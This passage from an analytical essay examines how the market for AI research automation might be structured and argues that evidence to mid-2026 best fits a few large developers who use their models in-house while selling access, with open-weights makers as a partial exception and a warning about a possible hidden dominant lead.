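The popular reading of Drexler suggests a broad market in which many specialised firms sell parts of the research process. At the other extreme, one developer would have research automation that nobody else could match, and would decide alone what to sell. In an intermediate case, a few large developers would use their best models for their own research and sell access to models that outsiders can use for some research.

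The evidence up to mid-2026 best fits a market with a few large developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have traded small leads, and all three use their models in their own research while selling them to others. Their rivalry gives ordinary customers a choice of suppliers, but it is much less help to a firm that wants to become a fourth large developer, because all three companies' contracts restrict competing use.

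Specialists exist, but most depend on a large developer's general model or sell mainly to large developers. Makers of open-weights models, most of them Chinese, are a partial exception. If their models became good enough for most AI research, the market could become much broader even if the largest developers stayed ahead.

A single developer could still become dominant, but it would need a gain that compounds faster than rivals can copy it, and enough chips to use it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could then become a large difference in power. The public scores show no such lead up to June 2026, but they would not reliably reveal one that a developer kept to itself.
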